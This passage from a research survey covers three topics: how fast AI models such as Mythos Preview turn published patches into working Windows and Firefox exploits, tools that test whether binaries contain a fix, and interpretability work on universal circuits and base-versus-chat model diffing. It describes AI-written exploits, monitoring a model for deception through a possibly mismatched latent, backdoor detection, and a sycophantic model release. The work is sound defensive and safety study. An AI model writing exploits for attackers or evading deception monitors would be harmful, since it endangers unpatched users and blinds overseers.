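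Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each crashed Windows using 13 of the flaws, Opus 4.8 using 15, and Mythos Preview using 18. Mythos Preview produced its first crash after 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200. Only Mythos Preview also gained full control of the system. It did so with eight different exploits, which cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

The models worked without human help once an attempt had begun. People had already built the test environment and prepared the output of Ghidra and ghidriff, which took about two hours for all the files and isn't included in the reported times. The reported times are also only for the fastest of the three attempts on each flaw. Xiao and colleagues report no attempts without the list of changes, so their results don't show how much the list helped.

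Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one of the "unlikely" ones. Postponing updates because of these ratings may therefore be riskier than the ratings indicate.

### How fast patches spread

Xiao and colleagues compare their results with older cases in which defenders had weeks to apply patches. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw of 2023 appeared after about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

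These intervals don't measure how long it took to read the patches, since attackers may have had other reasons to wait. WannaCry used an exploit that was older than the patch. As early as 2004, Flake found the flaw that the Windows encryption update fixed in under an hour, though finding a flaw is much less work than writing a reliable exploit.

Under Microsoft's automatic update service for companies, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of enrolled machines, and the service doesn't force a restart until the eleventh day. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, published the source code of the repairs a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. If Mythos Preview had started as soon as the repair became public, it would have had its first Firefox exploit 18 days before users could install the new version. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly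 weekly schedule.

Attackers with a working exploit must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine on its own, and exploiting that engine is usually only the first step in attacking a browser. The Windows exploits require an account on the machine. Still, the study gives little support for waiting weeks to patch on the assumption that exploits take weeks to write.

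### PHP2Shell

Four months later, there was an example from outside the laboratory: PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers had noticed the bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*. Then a team at the security company Calif developed working exploits with the help of AI. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026.

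Someone was trying to exploit the flaws before a patch existed, so the case is not a clean test of how fast attackers can read one. Tsai (2026) records in *PHP2Shell* that Amazon traced an attempt to October 17, and there were rumours that exploits had leaked. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, mass activity began shortly after the release.

Most of this activity seems to have failed. By October 26, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, but SC Media UK knew of no public report of a successful attack on a real organization (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers 35 times, but he had set them up in a way that favoured the attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked an intrusion at a European government agency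 to PHP2Shell, then withdrew the claim.

A serious case did emerge before the end of the month. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who used AI to help take full control of 25 servers. By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted.

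Attempts to exploit the flaws followed quickly, but successful mass exploitation did not, at least in October. It is unclear whether this was because the flaws were difficult to exploit or because administrators reacted so fast. Some took their websites offline until they could install the fix. The head of Trail of Bits, a security company, said it had an unreleased exploit that worked on standard PHP servers. If so, a skilled team could write a reliable exploit within days.

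### Does this binary contain the fix?

Administrators also need to know whether the program they are running contains the repair, and its version number may not show this. Software distributors often copy a repair into the older version they already ship, so the number stays the same. The PHP project repaired version 8.3 in release 8.3.36, but *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) warns that a fully patched Ubuntu 24.04 Linux server still reports PHP 8.3.6. For a device whose maker doesn't publish the source code, the binary may be the only evidence.

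Similarity search can find the relevant function in that binary but, as CEBin's developers acknowledged, it can't tell whether the function has been patched. For example, one fix in the network tool tcpdump only raised the limit in two length checks from 8 bytes to 12. That change is smaller than many of the compiler differences that similarity networks learn to ignore. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Engine for Compilation-Free Patch Presence Testing*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried using CLAP, one of the language-model methods Shi and colleagues tested, to distinguish patched functions from vulnerable ones. It classified nearly all functions as vulnerable.

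*Locate, Then Reason* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity only to find the relevant code. Its tool, PatchAlign, needs the patch's source code and compiled copies of the vulnerable and patched versions. A language model analyzes these in advance and writes a plan of which differences to look for.

PatchAlign has to find the repaired function even when the compiler has inlined it into a larger one, as in an optimized build of tcpdump. It cuts every function into overlapping pieces, small enough for an embedding network to process whole, and looks for pieces that resemble the known function. It then compares individual instructions and checks whether the callers and callees also match, allowing for inlining. This put the right code among the first ten candidates in 97.5% of searches, compared with 79.2% for a simpler search.

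The language model checks the candidates in order until it finds one that matches or contains the known function. Following the plan, it then compares this candidate with the vulnerable and patched versions to decide whether the fix is present.

Wang and colleagues tested PatchAlign on 496 stripped binaries, half of them vulnerable, covering 62 vulnerabilities in four open-source projects. It classified 97.2% of the binaries correctly when the model was given decompiled code and 94.0% when it was given assembly. React, an older tool, reached 74.6%, even though it was allowed to use function names to find the code. When React was given the locations found by PatchAlign instead, the number of binaries in which it had no code to test fell from 125 to 9. Its accuracy rose only to 76.0%, so failure to find the right function accounted for only a small part of React's errors.

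With decompiled code, PatchAlign gave a definite verdict on 468 binaries, and every one was correct. All 14 errors were among the other 28. It didn't find the relevant code in 20 binaries and treated them as unaffected, but nine were vulnerable. It missed one function because Ghidra had given some data fields the wrong names and the language model relied on those names. A "not found" result therefore leaves open whether the program is vulnerable.

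A PatchAlign test takes about half an hour and costs seven cents in language-model fees. The tool currently handles only programs for 64-bit Intel-type processors, so it can't test many of the connected devices whose software is hardest to check in other ways.

SyLares, a tool by Li and colleagues, uses a language model to translate parts of the source code and of the decompiled binary into logical formulas. It leaves the final decision to a solver, a program that can prove whether two formulas are equivalent. One repair in the encryption library OpenSSL replaced a test for "at least 771" with a test for "equal to 771". In the decompiled binary, the new test appeared as an exclusive-or with 771, which gives zero only if the two numbers are equal. The model rewrote it as an equality, which the solver could match with the patched version.

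SyLares doesn't need to compile either version, but somebody has to locate the function first. Li and colleagues tested it on 4,480 cases from 73 vulnerabilities. Its F1 was 0.83 in the best combination of compiler and processor and between 0.74 and 0.78 in the others. Even in the best combination, 18% of the functions it labeled as patched were still vulnerable. The F1 fell to 0.68 when the language model made the decision instead of the solver. But the solver's proof depends on the language model's translation being correct, and the model's mistakes caused about 20% of the failures. Li and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so a newer one might translate more reliably.

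*Behavioral Containment* (Yang, Luo and Li, 2026) presents SBind, a tool that compares the decompiled binary directly with the source code, without a language model or neural network. SBind represents a function as paths, each a sequence of operations from entry to an exit. To look for a repair, it considers only the paths that run through the changed lines and checks whether the old or the new version's paths fit the binary better.

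SBind correctly classified 152 of 208 stripped binaries (73%), compared with 122 for SBridge, the best earlier tool of this kind. Its F1 score was 0.70 and SBridge's was 0.51. SBind missed 38 of the 104 vulnerable binaries, including 20 of the 24 from the video software FFmpeg. It treats "less than" and "less than or equal to" as the same operation because compilers often exchange them. If a repair only changes one into the other, a common way to fix an off-by-one error, SBind's paths would be the same before and after the repair.

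While repeating SBridge's tests, Yang and colleagues found that its published accuracy was too high. In one search, SBridge tied 185 of 534 candidates for first place, and its developers counted this as a success because the right function was among them. They also left out the searches for which SBridge returned no result, almost a fifth of the total. Counting such ties and missing results as failures reduced SBridge's share of correct first results on stripped binaries from 71% to 46%. The developers acknowledged the problems.

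## Recognizing known features and circuits in new networks, 2015–2026

Unlike two copies of a library function, separately trained neural networks have no common source. A network's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes an input, start at random values, and training adjusts them. Two networks that start from different values end up with different weights, even if their design and training data are the same. Somebody who has worked out a circuit in one network can reuse that work on another only if training produced the same circuit there. Universality is the idea that this happens regularly.

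### Curve detectors

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of an image-recognition network on the same photographs, starting each from different random weights. The four were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. To find out whether they also contained the same neurons, the researchers ran one set of images through all four and recorded every neuron's activations. They then matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same layer of another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, some neurons had almost exact counterparts, with correlations near 1, but others had none, and the weakest of these best matches had a correlation of about 0.3.

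Li and colleagues also tried giving every neuron its own partner in the other network. This made no difference for most neurons, but where it did, the forced pairs were often much worse. The researchers suggest that one network might use six neurons to represent faces where another uses five, so the sixth would have to pair with something almost unrelated. QBinDiff has a similar problem when it pairs functions that have no real counterpart.

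*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made three "speculative claims" about neural networks. One of them, universality, is that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. A main example was the curve detector, which in the image network InceptionV1 is a neuron that responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each curve detector prefers one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. A curve detector gets its input mostly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights from simpler curve detectors with a similar orientation are strongly positive along the path of the curve, and the weights from those with the opposite orientation are negative. Olah and colleagues set these weights by hand, following their own description, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

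"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) reported curve detectors in four network designs, and found some simple features again in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. The paper called this evidence "anecdotal" and warned that correlation alone would not establish universality, the claim that different networks learn similar features and circuits. A neuron that responds to the texture of fur and one that responds to the bodies of dogs, for example, will often be active on the same pictures. The paper said that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it mostly failed, they would have to concentrate on a few important models.

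### A test for induction heads

The closest equivalent of a library signature comes from language models. Most of these are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer contains many attention heads. At each token, each head assigns a weight to every token so far and passes on information from those with the highest weights.

An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" earlier, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the token before it, so the first "Dursley" is marked as preceded by "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to the token with that record and copies it.

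Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define the head by its behaviour on random tokens that repeat. It must do two things:

- *Prefix matching:* it attends to the token that came next the last time.
- *Copying:* it makes the model more likely to output the token it attends to.

Suppose the input is `moss 41 violin moss 41 violin`. The head should attend to the first `41` at the second `moss`, to the first `violin` at the second `41`, and to the second `moss` at the second `violin`. If it gives these tokens 90%, 80% and 70% of its attention at those positions, its prefix-matching score is the average, 0.8. Random tokens are useful because the model cannot guess what comes next from grammar or meaning.

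*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) tests for induction heads using 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. It counts heads that score above 0.3 as induction heads, while attention spread at random would score about 0.008. Scores form a continuum, so the threshold is a choice, but it is far above chance.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads formed abruptly early in training in models of every size with at least two layers. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum reports that he used the same definition to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which other organizations had trained. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model that processes both speech and text, the heads with high prefix-matching scores were similar for both.

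The test can also distinguish new components from known ones, much as library signatures do for code. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies "opinion heads", which carry an opinion from the prompt into the model's answer. These might have been ordinary induction heads copying the user's words. Of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only seven passed both parts of the test, and the paper concludes that opinion heads work differently from induction heads.

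Researchers disagree about whether identifying induction heads requires testing for both prefix matching and copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that prefix matching is enough, because nearly all heads contribute to copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tried to trace which training examples produce induction heads, and got worse results when it measured only prefix matching. A head that attends to the right token may not copy it, so dropping the copying test seems risky.

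A head that passes the test may also do things the textbook description doesn't cover. In another comment on Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealized patterns. For heads that record the previous token, this preserved 99% of their contribution to the model's predictions. For induction heads, a simple rule preserved about 65%, and allowing for slightly longer patterns raised this to about 75%.

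### Sparse autoencoders

Attention heads are separate parts of a network, but features are harder to isolate because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A network can also spread one feature across many neurons, which lets it represent more features than it has neurons.

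A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to separate these features. It rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has a direction in activation space, and its own activation says how much of that direction to add. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, use a common version in which *x* is the list of activations and *x̂* is the reconstruction:

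a = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_lat))

x̂ = W_dec a + b

The encoder matrix W_enc calculates a score for every latent, ReLU changes negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the *k* highest. The columns of the decoder matrix W_dec are the latents' directions, and *b* and *b_lat* are learned offsets. Training reduces the loss

‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

which is the squared reconstruction error relative to the size of the activations. A small extra term keeps latents from falling out of use.

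Suppose a layer has two neurons, the dictionary has the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and *k* is 1. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions and the offsets are zero. For the activations (4, 4), the latents score 4, 4 and 5.6. The autoencoder keeps the third and reconstructs 5.6 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.36, 4.48). The squared error is 0.64 and the squared length of the original is 32, so the loss is 0.64 / 32, or 0.02. Real dictionaries have thousands of latents or more, and Ognev and colleagues keep 128 at a time.

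To label a latent, researchers look at the text that activates it most, or have a language model do so. Public collections of autoencoders exist for several model families. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, made for Google's Gemma models, and others made for Qwen and Llama. These collections are the closest counterpart to a library of signature files, but each autoencoder is specific to one layer of one model, so a new model normally needs new autoencoders and labels.

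*Language Defaults Before Content* points out that anyone who works only with latents cannot see what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so a catalogue of latents also omits it. In Ognev and colleagues' tests, autoencoders trained separately for each of four models explained an average of 83% of the variance in the activations. The remaining 17% might be noise, but it might also include features that nobody has labelled.

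### Pairing features by correlation

The latents of two models come in no particular order, and their directions lie in different spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions. Researchers therefore compare when the latents are active. They run the same text through both models, record each latent's activation at every token, and calculate the Pearson correlation for each possible pair:

ρ = average of (a − mean of a) × (b − mean of b) / (σ_a σ_b)

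Here *a* and *b* are the two latents' activations and σ is their standard deviation. The result is 1 if the activations rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 if they are unrelated. It doesn't change if one model's activations are generally larger than the other's.

Suppose that latent A in an already studied model has the label "legal agreements", and that a new model has two candidates, B1 and B2:

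| Word | A | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lease | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| contract | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| expired | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Correlation with A** | | **0.94** | **0.99** |

Over the first six words, B2 looks like the better match. If the text continues with "a newspaper", and only B2 responds to "newspaper", with an activation of 3, B2's correlation falls to 0.74 and B1's rises to 0.95. B2 seems to represent things printed on paper. Every paper in the first six words was also an agreement, so a feature for paper couldn't be distinguished from one for agreements. Real comparisons use far more text, but the same mistake can occur whenever the text lacks cases where two features differ.

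In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens to compare the neurons of five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. They then repeated the search after randomly rotating the activations in each layer, which keeps the information but mixes the neurons together. A neuron's excess correlation is the difference between the two results, averaged over the four models. It measures how much better the neuron matches individual neurons than arbitrary mixtures of them.

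In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and was 4.16% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary. They compared models with the same design and training data, so models that differ more should have even less in common by this measure.

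The neurons that did recur were usually easy to interpret. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another is active in medical texts. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages. It also found that removing universal neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse.

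### Dictionaries that disagree

A low match rate for neurons could mean that neurons are the wrong unit. If two networks spread the same features over their neurons in different ways, sparse autoencoders should find the features in both. However, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same data from different random starting weights and found that they learned different features. Ognev and colleagues cite this result as evidence that most latents differ between separately trained autoencoders. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related point in its subtitle, "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

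Cataloguing features is difficult because two autoencoders can learn different features from the same network. If a known latent has no match in a new model, the feature may be absent, or the new autoencoder may have divided the same activations differently. Similarly, if a library signature has no match in a binary, the library may be absent or compiled differently, but the analyst can at least recompile it with other settings and compare the bytes.

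Ognev and colleagues avoided having to pair latents afterwards by training one shared dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a latent with a given number is meant to stand for the same thing in all four. During training, the latents used for a stretch of text are chosen half the time from the models' combined scores and half the time from a single model's scores. The loss also includes the error in reconstructing the other models' activations from one model's latent activations.

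The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate autoencoders. Its latents' activations were also 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of latents trained separately and paired afterwards. Some of this agreement is built in, because training rewards it. Ognev and colleagues ran a better test by adding a model that was not used in the original training, Hunyuan-1.8B, from another company. They froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder, which reconstructed Hunyuan's activations as well as an autoencoder trained just for that model. This is the closest anyone has come to loading an existing signature file for a new network, although it still requires a training run.

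The labels carried over less completely. Only 17.2% of the latents had a shared label that scored 0.9 or higher for clarity in at least one model. Those labels averaged 0.85 across all four models. Scores for the latents' effects on a model's output correlated at only 0.48 between models. Ognev and colleagues conclude that two models may activate the same latent in similar contexts but use the information differently.

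### The same method with different details

Comparing circuits also requires deciding how similar two must be to count as the same. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied small networks whose complete algorithm they could work out. One task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 gives 2 on a 12-hour clock. The networks used 113 or 118 in place of 12.

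Such a network can turn each number into an angle and add the angles. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / n)

where *n* is the number of hours and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer. On a 12-hour clock, 2 scores 1 as the answer to 9 + 5 whether *k* is 1 or 5. The wrong answer 3 scores 0.87 with *k* = 1 and −0.87 with *k* = 5. Both versions work, and a network can add the scores from several frequencies to make the right answer stand out more.

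Chughtai and colleagues showed that this is a special case of a method for combining elements of any finite group, such as rotations of a polygon or rearrangements of five objects. They trained two kinds of network on seven groups, four times each, and all learned the general method. But the networks differed in which versions of it they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them, even when only the random starting weights differed. In 50 runs on rearrangements of five objects, most networks used two versions, but some used more. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for "weak universality", in which networks share principles, and against "strong universality", in which they share specific circuits.

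A signature for such a circuit would have to describe the method and leave the frequencies open, much as Ghidra's full hash leaves out specific constants. Somebody would need to understand the method first to know which details can vary, whereas for library code the linker's records show which bytes can.

Experts can disagree about whether two circuits use the same method. Earlier research described two ways networks do modular addition, nicknamed "clock" and "pizza", as a counterexample to universality. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also concludes that the supposed counterexamples support universality, because the pizza representation is a simplified projection of a more general one. These results cover only modular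 addition. They make universality more plausible, but at a level of abstraction that is less useful for deciding what to look for in a particular network.

There is less evidence from larger models. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compares circuits in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama by the share of connections they have in common. Between model families, the share was 0.68 to 0.73 for modular arithmetic and 0.49 to 0.61 for factual questions. Two Llama models of different sizes had more in common. The comparison first pairs the models' features by correlation, so any wrong pairs affect the figures.

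### Where the comparison with signatures breaks down

FLIRT compares stored bytes with the bytes of a new program. This method doesn't carry over to networks, because the weights of two separately trained induction heads can look completely different. Their positions don't reliably identify them either. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model three times from the same random starting weights, apart from those tied to its vocabulary, and varied the order of the training data. The three runs produced a total of 12 induction heads in a model with 144 heads, and no two runs had one in the same place. *What, Where, and How* (2026) likewise found that information about the structure of program code is in early layers of a DeepSeek model but in late layers of a Qwen model.

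The induction test therefore checks behaviour, as if an analyst identified a sorting function by giving it lists to sort. It gives little evidence about behaviour on other inputs. Olah and colleagues had seven kinds of evidence for their curve detectors and still couldn't rule out that the neurons respond to something else in rare cases. Nobody can yet read a large network's weights the way an analyst who doubts a library label can read the whole function.

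Circuits also have no agreed boundaries. Researchers have to decide which parts of a network belong to a circuit, whereas a function starts at one address and returns at another. An induction circuit is usually described as two kinds of attention head. Fittschen and colleagues copied six such heads from a trained model into one with random weights, to measure how much of the trained model's advantage they would transfer. After both models had trained on another 30 million words, the six heads alone provided 15% of the advantage. Together with the model's first layer, they provided 79%, although the first layer alone provided only 14%. The heads rely on a constant signal from that layer, which the usual description doesn't mention.

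Automatic methods for finding circuits have the same difficulty. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeatedly extracted circuits for matching verbs to their subjects in five language models. The circuits preserved most of each model's accuracy but contained different connections. Circuits found with different sets of words overlapped about as much as those found with different samples from the same set, which suggests that most of the differences came from the extraction. Two research groups could therefore publish different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model.

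A matching signature for a long function is also strong evidence of a common origin, since programmers working independently are unlikely to produce the same bytes. When separately trained networks contain similar circuits, it is probably because the circuit is a good solution to a problem they share, which may no longer be true for a network with a new design or different training data. But a network that descends from another can inherit its circuits. Fittschen and colleagues trained three models from the weights of a model that already had induction heads. Although they had replaced its vocabulary, three of its induction heads stayed in the same place in all three runs.

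Researchers also built an induction circuit by hand, without copying any trained weights. After 30 million words of training, a model that started with this circuit predicted text as well as one that started from the trained model. So they understand the circuit well enough to write their own version. Very few other circuits have passed such a test.

### Familiar parts in new roles

Even a correct match may leave much of a component's function unknown. Olsson and colleagues found heads in a model with 13 billion parameters that pass the induction test but also do more. One helps translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that should come next in the other language. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85, higher than the 0.75 of a head that mainly copies text word for word.

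Models also reuse parts between tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the circuit for working out which person in a sentence receives something with the circuit for naming an object's colour. About 78% of the attention heads were the same. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), models partly reused the same heads for subject-verb agreement across 29 languages, mostly where the languages mark agreement in similar ways. Researchers who already know a reused part can use that knowledge when they study a new task. But calling those 28 neurons a "calendar circuit" after the first task studied would be misleading.

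A component's importance can change as well. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this on 12 models, giving each ten examples of a task and then a new case to solve. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads did much more.

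The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. But Yin and Steinhardt also found that some heads score highly on both tests, so researchers had probably attributed effects of function-vector behaviour to induction heads in earlier experiments. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads and changed during training, so a label that was right for an early version of a model could be wrong for the finished one.

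Researchers who fail to recognize a known circuit may spend weeks working it out again. A false match could do more harm, because they may stop looking. Suppose a developer has labelled a latent "intends to deceive" in one model and monitors the next model using a latent that seems to match. If the new latent actually responds to stories about liars, the monitor will raise alarms about fiction and may miss deception in ordinary work. FLIRT was designed to favor missed matches over false ones. That preference makes sense here too, but it is harder to follow because nobody has a list of correct matches to measure the error rate against.

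Researchers can reduce the risk by intervening in the new model, for instance by removing a component to see whether the expected behaviour disappears. Correlation isn't a substitute for this test. Ognev and colleagues found latents that responded to particular tokens in all four models, but artificially activating them never steered the models' output.

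## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, 2019–2025

Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which takes far less computation than the original training. If fine-tuning changes only a small part of what happens inside the network, researchers could study just those changes, an approach they call model diffing.

Model diffing was proposed well before there was a good method for it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to 2018 and to OpenAI's Clarity team, which Chris Olah led. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, posted in November 2019, describes it as a systematic way to find out how models differ in their high-level concepts. Someone supervising training could use it to follow how a model was changing. The team also measured its progress with an "auditing game",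 in which one researcher might alter an image network so that it labelled pictures of a dog with a cat as rifles, and another had to find the alteration without looking at the mistakes.

By 2024 Olah was at Anthropic, where he and Lindsey's team made the comparison with programming explicit. Programmers review software one change at a time, so safety reviewers might concentrate on how a model differs from one already in use. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) ask whether comparing models this way could have stopped OpenAI from releasing an update that made its model extremely sycophantic.

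In programming, reading only the changes is safe if somebody has read the original, but nobody has done the equivalent for a large base model. Dumas and colleagues note that base models can probably show sycophancy and similar behaviour too, though perhaps less often or in different situations. Model diffing would not show a problem that was already in the base model and that fine-tuning did not change.

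### The same layout with different numbers

In binary diffing, most of the effort goes into pairing the functions. Once paired, most may turn out to be the same, as in the recalled brake controllers. Pairing is trivial for a fine-tuned model and its base. Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the layout, so neuron 500 of layer 13 in one model corresponds to neuron 500 of layer 13 in the other.

The layouts of a fine-tuned model and its base match so well that researchers can swap parts between them. Dumas and colleagues took the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, and gradually replaced its layers with those of the chat version, which Google had fine-tuned for conversation. With half the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but kept the base model's directness. When the researchers asked early mixtures who had trained them, the mixtures named ChatGPT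 and OpenAI. The model correctly gave its name as Gemma and its maker as Google only after the replacement reached layer 20 to 25. Dumas and colleagues suspect that the chat layers represented being a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot most common in their training data.

Finding the parts that changed is harder, because training can change nearly every weight slightly. Even LoRA can do this, although it keeps the original weights fixed and only adds the product of two thin matrices to them. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) uses LoRA with matrices of width 32 on a model whose activations have 960 numbers. For a 960 by 960 weight matrix, LoRA trains only 61,440 numbers, but the matrices' product can change all 921,600 weights. A list of changed weights would therefore include almost everything. It would also be hard to interpret,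 because a change of a thousandth in one weight means nothing by itself, whereas an analyst can read a changed instruction.

Researchers therefore usually run the same text through both models and compare their activations, looking for differences in what the models represent. This comparison covers only the text they choose. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a rare phrase that the text doesn't contain, the comparison is unlikely to reveal it. BinDiff, by contrast, examines every function the disassembler finds, including those the program rarely runs.

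Earlier research gave some reason to expect that fine-tuning adds few new parts to a model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) cite Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing components, and Prakash and colleagues, who found that it strengthens existing circuits. Lindsey and colleagues cite further evidence that fine-tuning can mask an ability in a way that is easy to reverse, like a wrapper around the old mechanism. But Minder and colleagues consider the general claim unproven, since many of these studies looked at one narrow change or used toy models. If it is true, there would be few new parts to read, but a list of them would leave out most of the changes, which would lie in how the model uses its old parts.

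### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several sets of activations. The activations can come from different layers of one model or, for model diffing, from the same layer of two models.

Let *h_base* and *h_chat* be the activations of the base model and the chat model at the same point in the same text. For each latent *j*, the encoder reads both and calculates a single activation:

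f_j = ReLU(e_base,j · h_base + e_chat,j · h_chat + b_j)

Each model has its own decoder, which multiplies this activation by a direction for that model and adds up the results:

ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_base,j + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_chat,j + b_chat

A latent is therefore always active in both models or in neither, but its direction and the direction's length (its norm) can differ between them. If a concept exists only in the chat model, its latent doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations, so the norm of *d_base,j* should shrink to nearly zero.

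Training reduces the loss

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the L1 penalty, which grows with the strength of every active latent and so keeps most latents at zero. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The penalty adds the norms of a latent's two directions separately, which creates much more pressure to remove a weak direction completely than treating them as one long vector would. Suppose a latent's direction has norm 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. The sum is 1.1, and cutting the 0.1 to zero lowers it by 0.1. The norm of the single long vector would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and the same cut would lower it by only about 0.005. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that latents exclusive to one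 model do not appear unless the penalty adds the norms separately.

### Sorting latents by decoder norm

Once the crosscoder is trained, researchers can sort its latents by comparing the two norms. Minder and colleagues calculate the relative norm as

½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

which is 0 if only the base model uses the latent, 0.5 if the norms are equal and 1 if only the chat model uses it. Here are three invented latents:

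| Latent | Base norm | Chat norm | Relative norm | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.55 | shared |
| dialogue with a phone's assistant | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.05 | base-only |
| declining a request | 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.98 | chat-only |

Minder and colleagues classify latents with values from 0 to 0.1 as base-only, 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and 0.9 to 1 as chat-only. They leave the rest unlabeled.

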